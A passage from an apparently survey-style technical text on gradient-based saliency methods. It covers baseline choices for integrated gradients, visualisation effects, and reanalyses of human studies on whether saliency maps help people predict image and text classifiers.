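The multiplication also gives exactly zero to any pixel that matches the reference, however strongly the network responds to it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee explored this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark on the map, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that painting them grey wouldn't change the network's answer.

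This problem matters for X-rays, where air appears dark. With a black reference, the dark gap around a collapsed lung would receive almost no attribution, even if the network's diagnosis depended on it. The same problem occurs with medical records. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, but a reference of 0 makes the measurement look irrelevant.

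The blind spot also hides the importance of strokes that are absent from an image. For example, closing the loops of a white handwritten 3 on a black background turns it into an 8. The pixels that would have to change are black, so integrated gradients with a black reference gives them zero attribution. The plain gradient can show that brightening them would lower the score for "3", which is useful for predicting the network's response to an edited digit.

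Sundararajan and colleagues said that a black reference image may give cleaner pictures of edges than random noise does. They explained that zeros work as a reference for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But zero doesn't always represent an absence of information. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) gives the example of an angle in a physics experiment, where 0 is a particular direction.

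Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a reference of one colour:

| Reference | What it changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Image as far as possible from the photograph | Every pixel differs from its reference value | It contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred copy | Pixels of any colour can receive attribution | Pixels that resemble their neighbours receive little |
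| Random noise | No single colour is invisible | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Average over many noise images | Chance matches even out | It takes more computation |
| Average over training images | "Missing" means "could have any usual value" | It takes more computation |

The last row is expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients* (2019). The method repeatedly picks a random training image as the reference and a random point on the line from that image to the input. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the input and the reference, and averages the results. The attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its average output over the training images.

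In the two-pixel network, suppose training images have an average brightness of 0.4 at one position. With expected gradients, a black pixel there would receive an attribution of 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2 instead of zero. But a pixel with a brightness of exactly 0.4 would receive zero, because the contributions from lighter and darker references cancel. For a linear network, expected gradients therefore moves the blind spot from black to the average brightness. In a deep network, the slopes differ from path to path, so the contributions may not cancel.

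None of these references is clearly the best. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that random noise is as unfamiliar to the network as a black image. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that expected gradients often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in the score. Training images and uniform noise did well as references, and so did the blurred reference, especially when the test itself removed pixels by blurring them.

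### Noise and the way software draws a map

Plain-gradient maps look speckled because the slopes of a deep ReLU network vary erratically, and each dot correctly shows the slope at its pixel. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so a network that uses one gains little from using the next, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image or along a path cancels much of this variation, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that ordinary integrated gradients still leaves noise outside the object and proposes a different path to reduce it.

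How much speckle people see also depends on how the software combines a pixel's red, green and blue gradients into one brightness value. Suppose the gradients are 0.4 for red, −0.4 for green and 0 for blue. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 0.4. Adding the absolute values, as some SmoothGrad maps do, gives 0.8. Sturmfels and colleagues added the attributions before taking the absolute value, which would give 0 here.

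Clipping has a similarly large effect. If one pixel scores 100 and the pixels on a dog score about 2, the dog appears at 2% of full brightness and is nearly invisible. If the software caps all scores at 4, the dog appears at 50%. The cap makes the map readable, but every pixel that scored above the cap then looks equally important.

Most software also stretches each map to fill the whole range from dark to bright. Sundararajan and Taly found that after they randomised the network, the attributions for the original class added up to nearly zero, but the pictures kept their full contrast. A viewer can't tell from such a map how strongly the image supports the network's answer.

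Zhao, Li and Berger tested how such choices affect people in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023). They drew Grad-CAM maps as masks, contour lines or heat maps and asked people whether each map matched the object in the photograph. The drawing style changed people's answers. People were also more likely to accept maps that covered too much of the object than maps that covered too little. They were more likely to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low, too.

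These judgements could affect predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that labels a photograph of a beagle "grass". If the map seems to fit the dog, a viewer will probably predict "beagle" and be wrong.

### The case for structure

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to value cleaner maps even so. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible images, called the data manifold. A few directions of small change lead from one realistic image to another, for example by tilting a digit or thickening its strokes. These directions make up the tangent space at that image. The paper argues that people can understand an attribution only if it points largely in these directions.

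To find the directions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Changing one of these numbers slightly changes the rebuilt image in a realistic way, so each number supplies one direction. They then measured how much of an attribution $E$ lies in the tangent space $T_x$ at the image $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}_{T_x} E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

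The result is 1 if all of the attribution lies in the tangent space and 0 if none of it does. A random attribution scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ directions and $d$ pixels, or about 0.1 for digits with 10 directions and 1,024 pixels.

Apart from random attributions, the plain gradient had the lowest average score on all six datasets, which included small colour photographs, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and SmoothGrad all scored higher, though their order varied. On the small digits, the plain gradient scored 0.31 and input times gradient 0.40. Training the network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes raised the plain gradient's score to 0.68, a much bigger improvement than changing the formula.

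Bordt and colleagues then showed maps to 30 students, most of whom had no experience of machine learning. In 300 comparisons on small photographs, the students were asked which of two maps better highlighted the object. They chose input times gradient in 217 comparisons and the plain gradient in 36, and called the two similar in the rest. This task did not include integrated gradients, though multiplying by the input would probably help that method in the same way. In another task, students compared two randomly chosen attributions for the same digit. In 600 comparisons, they judged the one with the higher tangent-space score more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

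The students clearly preferred structure, but structure can come from the images alone. Bordt and colleagues note that a random attribution drawn from the tangent space would look structured but have nothing to do with the classifier, so they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their test on digits supports this caution. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. A ranking based only on the tangent space identified important pixels better than any of the attribution methods, even though it didn't use the classifier's gradients.

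Judging which picture better highlights a horse is also a different task from predicting a network's output. The students never had to predict an output, and they could answer by knowing where the horse was. Sturmfels and colleagues created an example in which the two tasks favor different maps. They altered images of digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner indicated the correct answer, then trained a network that was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on that corner. A smoothed edge detector, which uses no network, traced the digit neatly, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Someone asked which map better highlights the digit would choose the edge detector's, but only the expected gradients map would help them predict how changing the corner affects the network's output.

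## Do people predict image classifiers better with integrated gradients?

The most direct evidence comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021; published at NeurIPS 2022). People studied photographs with saliency maps, then predicted a network's answers for new photographs without maps. Integrated gradients helped people predict better than plain gradients did when the network relied on backgrounds, and the two methods helped about equally when it relied on fine details of leaves. Neither helped people predict a network that often confused two species of fox.

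### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants first had to pass a practice round and a quiz about the instructions. Each later test included one photograph they had just studied, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. This left 723 people, about 240 for each of three tasks.

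Within each task, the researchers divided people into eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw maps made with a different method: plain gradients, integrated gradients, input times gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion, which covers one patch of the photograph at a time and measures how the score changes. The seventh group saw no maps, and the eighth saw control maps, which highlight eye-catching parts of a photograph and do not depend on the network. If maps helped only by making people look more carefully, the control maps should have helped too.

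In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted which of two classes the network had chosen for seven new photographs. They could look back at the five training photographs while predicting, which eased the memory problem in Hase and Bansal's experiments. They never learned the true labels.

The tasks used different classifiers:

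- **Husky or wolf:** an InceptionV1 network that relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass.
- **Leaves:** a network that told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar overall shapes. It seemed to rely on veins or on the edges of the leaves.
- **Foxes:** a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

For the huskies and foxes, the researchers chose photographs so that the network was wrong on half of them, as Hase and Bansal had done. For the leaves, they relied on most people not knowing enough botany to name the plant.

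To measure how much a map helped, Colin and colleagues defined a utility score. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for photograph $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ photographs with maps, then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

The score divides the simulation accuracy of people who trained with maps by that of people who trained on the same photographs without them, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The overall score combines the three sessions as an area under a curve and closely matches the ratio of the two groups' average accuracies. For example, people with integrated gradients averaged 71.1% on huskies and wolves, compared with 61.6% for people without maps, which gives a score of 1.15.

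The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions, with utility scores in brackets.

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| Input times gradient | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
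| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |

On huskies and wolves, only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no map. Integrated gradients was 9.5 points ahead of no map and the plain gradient 4.0 points ahead, but neither lead was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On the leaves, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad all helped significantly. On the foxes, no method helped significantly.

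Accuracy with the control maps was 3.0 points lower than without maps on huskies, 3.8 points lower on foxes and 1.6 points higher on leaves. This only weakly supports Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Because people who saw control maps gained little or nothing, the larger gains with other maps probably came from information about the network rather than from extra effort.

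The plain-gradient maps showed only the size of the gradient, so the experiment didn't test the method's main theoretical advantage, its sign.

### How firm is the reversal?

People predicted the classifier better with integrated gradients on huskies and wolves, and slightly better with the plain gradient on leaves and foxes. Colin and colleagues reported how each method compared with no map, but not how the two compared with each other. We can estimate that from their published figures.

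Thirty people making 21 predictions each gives about 630 answers per group. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)}{630}}$$

This comes to between 2 and 3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because some people are better at the task than others, so 21 answers from one person contain less information than 21 answers from different people. The published F statistics compare the variation between groups with the variation between people in the same group, so we can use them to estimate a standard error that includes these differences.

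| Task | Integrated minus plain gradients | Standard error from answers alone | Standard error with differences between people | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | +5.5 points | 2.6 | 3.7 | −2 to +13 |
| Leaves | −1.3 points | 2.1 | 2.5 | −6 to +4 |
| Foxes | −1.4 points | 2.8 | 2.9 | −7 to +4 |

By this estimate, the husky result suggests that integrated gradients helped more, but chance could easily have produced it. The gaps on leaves and foxes are well within the range expected from chance. The gap reverses between huskies and leaves, changing by 6.9 points with a standard error of about 4.4, so the reversal could be chance too.

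The uncertainty may be larger still. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, followed the same design with 465 people to test explanations based on concepts (recognisable visual patterns such as fox ears). On huskies and wolves, people's scores within a group had a standard deviation of 17 to 24 points. With 30 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 5 points. The scores also did not follow the normal distribution that the usual tests assume, so Geng and colleagues used tests based on ranks.

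A larger experiment could settle the husky result cheaply. If the true gap is 5.5 points, a study would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 200 if people vary as much as they did in Geng and colleagues' study. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 on each group of 30, so two groups of 100 would cost about $330. Detecting a gap as small as the one for leaves would take about 800 people per group.

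The accuracies for each session show when the husky gap arose.

| Task and map | After 5 photographs | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, no map | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Husky or wolf, plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Husky or wolf, integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Leaves, no map | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Leaves, plain gradient | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
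| Leaves, integrated gradients | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% |

On huskies and wolves, people with integrated gradients were 13.5 points ahead of those with plain gradients after five photographs, but the two groups were level after 15. Integrated gradients may have helped people notice the backgrounds sooner without helping them predict the network better in the end. The overall utility score doesn't show this because it averages the sessions. But some of the 13.5-point gap is probably luck, because each figure comes from only about 210 answers and the gap is the largest of the nine between the two methods in the three tasks.

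*Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests, based on the leaf results, that the plain gradient gains less from additional training examples than integrated gradients does. But the two methods differ by only 2.9 points in the last session, with a standard error of at least 3.6, so the data don't establish this.

The results show more clearly that the task affects how useful the plain gradient is compared with the other maps. On huskies and wolves, it tied with input times gradient for last, 16.9 points behind Grad-CAM. On the leaves, it nearly tied with SmoothGrad for first, 2.2 points ahead of Grad-CAM. Compared with the average of the other five methods, it was 8.0 points behind on huskies and wolves and 2.1 points ahead on the leaves. This difference of about 10 points is roughly three times its standard error.

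### Broad backgrounds and fine veins

Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. When a network relies on a large patch of snow, the speckle in a plain-gradient map may break the patch into scattered dots, so the viewer can't easily tell whether the network uses the whole patch or some combination of small details. Speckle does less harm when the network relies on the veins and edges of a leaf, which are small and thin.

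Grad-CAM and occlusion have the opposite problem because their maps are made of large cells or patches. These can show that the background matters but are too coarse to pick out a single leaf vein. This fits the methods' strong results on huskies and wolves and their middling results on leaves.

If the plain gradient did badly on backgrounds because of speckle, averaging gradients should help there and make little difference on leaves. We can check this by comparing two pairs of methods. SmoothGrad adds averaging to the plain gradient. With the zero reference that Colin and colleagues used, integrated gradients and input times gradient both multiply by the input, but only integrated gradients averages gradients along a path. The table gives the difference in average accuracy for each pair, in percentage points. The last row shows the effect of multiplying the plain gradient by the input without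 averaging.

| Comparison | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad minus plain gradient | +8.4 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Integrated gradients minus input times gradient | +5.5 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Input times gradient minus plain gradient | +0.1 | −5.1 | −3.3 |

The SmoothGrad results fit the explanation well, since it clearly helped on backgrounds and barely helped on leaves. Averaging along a path also seems to have helped more on backgrounds, although it may have helped on leaves too. Multiplying by the input made no difference on huskies and wolves, but accuracy on leaves was 5.1 points lower with it. Integrated gradients may have done no better than the plain gradient on leaves because the gain from averaging only made up for the loss from multiplying.

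These comparisons are only suggestive. Each difference has a standard error of 2.5 to 3.7 points. Colin and colleagues also computed input times gradient from the size of the gradient, without its sign, so the second difference may come from the signs as well as the averaging.

A dog classifier that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2020 is a counterexample. It also relied on backgrounds, but people's ratings singled it out better with plain gradients than with integrated gradients. Those participants did not predict the classifier's answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, speckle doesn't always make a plain-gradient map useless for spotting a reliance on backgrounds.

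Colin and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and maps helped on only two tasks, one with broad features and one with fine features. Those tasks also differed in their photographs and in what people already knew about them. A stronger test would train the same type of network twice on similar photographs, once to rely on backgrounds and once to rely on fine textures, and then compare the two methods on both networks.

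### Why maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why no map helped with the foxes. One was that the maps were less faithful to the network. To test this, the researchers measured faithfulness with a deletion test, then repeated the analysis with two other automatic measures. The fox maps did not stand out as less faithful. On the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods scored among the best for faithfulness. Across methods, the relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

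Researchers mostly judge the newer variants of integrated gradients by insertion and deletion scores, but better scores may not improve people's predictions. However, deletion tests favour methods that use the same reference as the test, so a weak relation between the scores and usefulness doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant.

The maps might also have been too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by its size as a compressed JPEG file, which is smaller for simpler images. On huskies and wolves, simpler maps were strongly associated with better predictions. The leaf results were inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed.

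The researchers favor the explanation that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts mattered. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their length, their width or how pointed they are. For huskies and wolves, the location is often enough, because a viewer who notices that the map highlights snow can infer that the network is using the snow. For two similar foxes, the maps may highlight the same body parts for both answers.

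To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest for the two classes and measured how similar they looked using LPIPS. This measure compares images using a neural network's internal features and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Higher scores in the table mean that the patches from the two classes look more alike.

| Task | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Range across the six methods |
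|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.241–0.309 |
| Leaves | 0.334 | 0.411 | 0.277–0.440 |
| Foxes | 0.378 | 0.388 | 0.378–0.410 |

On average, the highlighted patches were most alike for the foxes, as they should be if the explanation is right. For huskies and wolves, the methods whose patches differed more between the two classes also helped people more, with almost no exceptions. Grad-CAM's patches differed most and its maps helped most, while the plain gradient and input times gradient had the most similar patches and helped least.

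Colin and colleagues suggest that maps stop being useful once the patches are similar enough. Integrated gradients on the leaves is an exception. Its similarity score of 0.411 is as high as any of the fox scores, yet people who trained with these maps were 8.3 points more accurate than people without maps. A fixed similarity threshold therefore doesn't separate the useful maps from the useless ones.

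People may have failed on the foxes because they didn't know what the network was responding to. *CRAFT* (2022) used the same three tasks to test a method that tries to show people this. It finds concepts inside a network and illustrates each one with the image crops that activate it most strongly. The method scored higher than all six kinds of saliency map on the first two tasks, but it still did no better than no explanation on the foxes. Either the crops didn't reveal the relevant details or the foxes were hard to predict for some other reason.

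Geng and colleagues later got a less favourable result for CRAFT, a utility score of 0.89 on huskies and wolves. Their own method, which also uses concepts, scored 1.25 on that task but only 0.98 on foxes. Explanations had less room to help with foxes in their study because people without explanations already predicted the network correctly for about 86% of the photographs, compared with 60% in Colin and colleagues' study.

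### Choosing the map for the right animal

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment in which the plain gradient did better than integrated gradients. Participants saw a photograph of an animal and four saliency maps, one for each of the network's four highest-scoring classes, and had to choose the map for the true class. The network, an older image classifier called VGG-16, correctly classified 96.6% of the animal photographs. The participants knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

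People chose correctly 31.7% of the time with plain gradients and 22.2% with integrated gradients, compared with 25% for guessing. Integrated gradients scored lowest of the nine methods, and Grad-CAM scored highest, at 43.9%. Integrated gradients may have done badly because each of its maps is multiplied by the same photograph, which can make the maps for different classes look alike.

The precision of these figures depends on how Samuel and colleagues divided the questions among the methods. Each survey had 24 questions and 20 to 25 respondents, or roughly 540 answers. If a survey covered a single method, the gap of 9.5 points would be about 3.5 times its standard error. If it covered nine methods equally, each would have only about 60 answers, and the gap would be little more than one standard error.

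Participants also rated the maps on five-point scales. When the network misclassified a photograph, they rated how well the maps for the true and predicted classes justified the mistake. They also rated how consistently the maps highlighted the same parts across photographs of the same kind of bird.

| Measure | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true class's map | 31.7% | 22.2% | Grad-CAM, 43.9% |
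| Maps justify a mistake | 3.26 | 3.11 | GradientSHAP, 3.38 |
| Maps are consistent | 3.79 | 3.82 | FullGrad, 4.51 |

The two methods received nearly the same ratings. Their averages differed by 0.15 and 0.03 points, while individual answers had standard deviations of around 1 point. Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy in the choice task but the lowest rating for consistency, so the measures rank the methods differently.

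Samuel and colleagues called the choice task a test of predictability, but participants matched a map to the name of an animal they could already see, rather than predicting the network's answer. They could choose the map that best outlined the animal without learning anything that would help them with another photograph. A method could also do well in this task and badly in Colin and colleagues' experiment. If a network relied on snow to recognise wolves, a faithful map for "wolf" would highlight the snow, and people looking for the outline of a wolf might reject it.

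### Naming the object

Several other studies ask people to name what is in a photograph, which can also show whether a map highlights recognisable pixels. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, turned this task into a guessing game with about 3,200 online workers. The software first revealed the 5% of pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, then revealed more if a worker couldn't identify the object or chose the wrong answer. A method does well in this game if people can recognise the object from few pixels.

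Lu and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided back-propagation and Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, but not integrated gradients. They scored each method by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels revealed, where higher is better.

| Order in which pixels appeared | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
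| Guided back-propagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |

SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on the food photographs but worse on the animal photographs. Grad-CAM did best on both, probably because it revealed connected regions while the other methods revealed scattered pixels. This advantage has little to do with how the network will classify another photograph. Lu and colleagues also note that a network may recognise an aeroplane from the sky around it. A method that faithfully revealed the sky would do badly in this game.

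*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses a similar task to test a method that scores whole shapes in a photograph instead of pixels. The researchers showed 43 people a heat map beside a photograph in which only the highest-ranked area was visible, and asked them what the object was. People answered correctly 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. The researchers call this forward simulation, but the correct answer was the object's true class, so people didn't have to predict what the network would say. The researchers compared integrated gradients with the other methods only in automatic tests, without showing its maps to people.

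*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a study in which 200 people saw photographs with at least two objects and a heat map for one of them, and had to say which class the model was focusing on. Since the map was on screen, they could answer by naming the highlighted object (label leakage). The task tests whether a map points to the intended object, but not whether people can predict the model without the map.

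Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) predicted a classifier's answers, but the classifier was simulated and its inputs were graphs of values over time. The researchers drew the heat maps themselves to vary how much each map overlapped with the part of the graph that determined the answer, from 55% to 100%. This design isolates the effect of a map's correctness, but it doesn't compare methods for computing maps. The heat maps also stayed on screen while people made their predictions.

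*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations based on bird parts, measures simulation accuracy, as Colin and colleagues did. It scores correct identification of the bird separately.

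## Do people read text classifiers better with integrated gradients?

People guess the topic of a news story better from the few words that integrated gradients ranks highest than from those the plain gradient ranks highest, but on film reviews the two methods work about equally well. When people predict the model's answer instead, which method helps more depends on the model. People who practise with integrated gradients highlights predict no better afterwards than people who never saw any. These results come mostly from BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018 and that researchers train further for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

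### How a word gets its score

As with other text networks, a word's score in BERT can be either the length of its gradient vector or the sum of the gradient's products with the embedding. BERT's embeddings have several hundred numbers, but with only two, the choice could look like this:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | (0.5, −2) | (3, 1) | 3.2 | −0.5 |
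| ending | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The word "dreadful" matters about three times as much as "ending" when words are scored by length, but "ending" ranks first and "dreadful" counts slightly against the class when they are scored by the sum of products.

Integrated gradients also needs a reference input. This can be embeddings of zeros or a text of the same length made entirely of padding, the filler that evens out the lengths of texts. The two differ because padding has its own embedding. Sample code for BERT from TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models, uses padding. With either reference, the path passes through lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. TextAttack's code takes only 10 steps along the path, fewer than the usual 20 to 300, so its attributions may not add up properly.

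### Guessing the label from a handful of words

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted Lu's 2021 guessing game from photographs to text. They trained BERT on film reviews (positive or negative) and on news items (world, sports, business or science), then picked 100 texts of each kind that it had classified correctly. For each text, workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that a method ranked highest, with dots in place of the rest, and chose a label or "I don't know". Five workers answered each question, and a text counted as recognised if the true label got more votes than any other answer. This part involved 400 workers, and a second part with misclassified texts involved another 400.

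The table gives the number of texts recognised out of 100. The overall score is an average weighted towards the harder questions, which are those with few words.

| Words shown | Reviews: integrated gradients | Reviews: plain gradient | Reviews: random words | News: integrated gradients | News: plain gradient | News: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 75 | 25 | 79 | 65 | 46 |
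| 10 | 81 | 81 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 57 |
| 20 | 87 | 73 | 41 | 87 | 69 | 70 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 | 55 | 79 | 80 | 77 |
| 40 | 87 | 85 | 54 | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| Overall score | 82.3 | 79.5 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 64.1 |

Integrated gradients had the highest overall score of the seven methods on both kinds of text. But with 100 texts, the difference between two of these counts has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat them as independent, and probably somewhat less because both methods used the same texts. The 14-point lead on news with five words is a little over twice that. Each overall score combines five counts on the same texts, so the standard error of the gap between overall scores is between 2.5 and 6 points, depending on how correlated the five counts are. The 2.8-point gap on reviews could easily be chance, but the 9.1-point gap on news is harder to dismiss as chance.

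Workers sometimes recognised a review's label from a few words but no longer recognised it when they saw more. This happened for 28 reviews with words chosen by integrated gradients and 31 with words chosen by the plain gradient. One stray word of praise can change how a handful of words reads, whereas extra pixels rarely make a cat harder to recognise.

The two methods also chose quite different words, with only about 16 of their top 40 for a review in common on average. Yet workers recognised 87 reviews from one method's words and 85 from the other's. A review usually contains many words that reveal its sentiment, so a method can do well on this task without finding the ones BERT relied on.

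### Do the axioms explain the result?

Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may have done best because it satisfies both sensitivity and implementation invariance, while each of the other gradient-based methods they tested violates one of them. Their own scores don't support this explanation very well.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
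| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Input times gradient | No | Yes | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepLift | Yes | No | 53.5 | 68.1 |

The plain gradient and input times gradient both satisfy implementation invariance and break sensitivity, but their scores on reviews are 27 points apart. The plain gradient scored less than 3 points below integrated gradients on reviews, despite breaking sensitivity. Attention weights, which describe how much the network draws on each word as it processes the text, can't satisfy implementation invariance because they depend on how the network is built. Averaged over all of BERT's layers, they still scored 78.5 on reviews and 76.9 on news, and they beat the plain gradient on news.

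A simpler explanation fits the results better. Multiplying the plain gradient by the embedding seems to lower scores, by a lot on reviews and hardly at all on news. If the reference was an embedding of zeros, integrated gradients differs from input times gradient only in averaging gradients along the path, and it scored 30 points higher on reviews and 10 points higher on news. Averaging may have offset the loss from multiplying, as it seemed to for the leaves in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

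### Texts that the model got wrong

BERT classified all the texts above correctly, so a worker who named the true label also named BERT's output. Workers could answer "sports" after seeing "goalkeeper" without learning anything about BERT. To tell whether workers are identifying the text's label or BERT's output, we need texts on which the two differ. Lu and colleagues repeated the game with 100 misclassified reviews and 100 misclassified news items, and again counted how often workers found the true label.

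| Words shown | Reviews: integrated gradients | Reviews: plain gradient | Reviews: random words | News: integrated gradients | News: plain gradient | News: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 33 | 19 | 50 | 29 | 15 |
| 10 | 44 | 39 | 45 | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| 20 | 31 | 37 | 43 | 37 | 23 | 26 |
| 30 | 38 | 31 | 49 | 34 | 25 | 23 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 38 | 26 | 23 | 24 |

These counts show how often workers recovered the true label, not how often they predicted BERT's answer. BERT misclassified every item, so a worker who named the true label failed to predict BERT. Workers who saw the five words chosen by integrated gradients recovered the true label of 50 news items. They can have named BERT's answer for at most the other 50, and probably for fewer, because those also include ties, "I don't know" and two labels that were neither true nor BERT's. For the plain gradient, the upper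 limit is 71. On reviews, the limits are 79 for integrated gradients and 67 for the plain gradient. Someone who wants to predict BERT's mistakes could therefore read the table as favouring the plain gradient on news and integrated gradients on reviews, the opposite of what the counts suggest. Lu and colleagues have published the individual answers, so a researcher who reran the classifiers could count how often workers named BERT's choice.

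It also matters which class the attributions were for, because words that support BERT's wrong answer should lead people away from the true label, while words that support the true label should lead them towards it. Lu and colleagues don't state which class they used. They relied on the default settings of Captum, a library of attribution code, but for a classifier the user has to supply the class, as TextAttack's code does by passing Captum a list of labels. We can't tell from the results either. Averaged over the five word counts, integrated gradients led workers to the true label less often than random words did on reviews (33 against 39), which looks like attributions for BERT's wrong answer, but more often on news (37 against 22), which looks like attributions for the true label.

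Lu and colleagues think the low counts show that BERT failed to pick up the right words, which would make the maps faithful. They attribute the high count for integrated gradients on news to completeness, which they think may highlight words that the model could still learn from. Both explanations are hard to accept together, because a map that faithfully shows a mistake should not also reveal the correct label. Completeness also holds for reviews, yet integrated gradients did barely better there than random words when five were shown. DeepLift, whose attributions are also designed to add up to the change in output, recovered only 28 news items from five words.

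### Predicting the model's own answers

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested how well people could predict a model's answers, and included both plain gradients and integrated gradients. The 123 participants read a question and a passage from Wikipedia, then marked the words they thought a BERT model would pick as its answer. Some saw the ten words with the highest attributions highlighted, and others saw no highlights. After each guess, everyone saw the model's real answer.

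One model answered most questions correctly, while the other had learned to find the last word of the question and return the first place where it occurs in the passage. González and colleagues included the second model because people tend to predict the answer they believe is correct, which works well for an accurate model but badly for this one. They also ran both models on passages with an added distractor sentence, which fools models more easily than people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer, leaving out each person's first 15 questions as practice.

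| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Accurate model, distractors added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Rule-following model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Rule-following model, distractors added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

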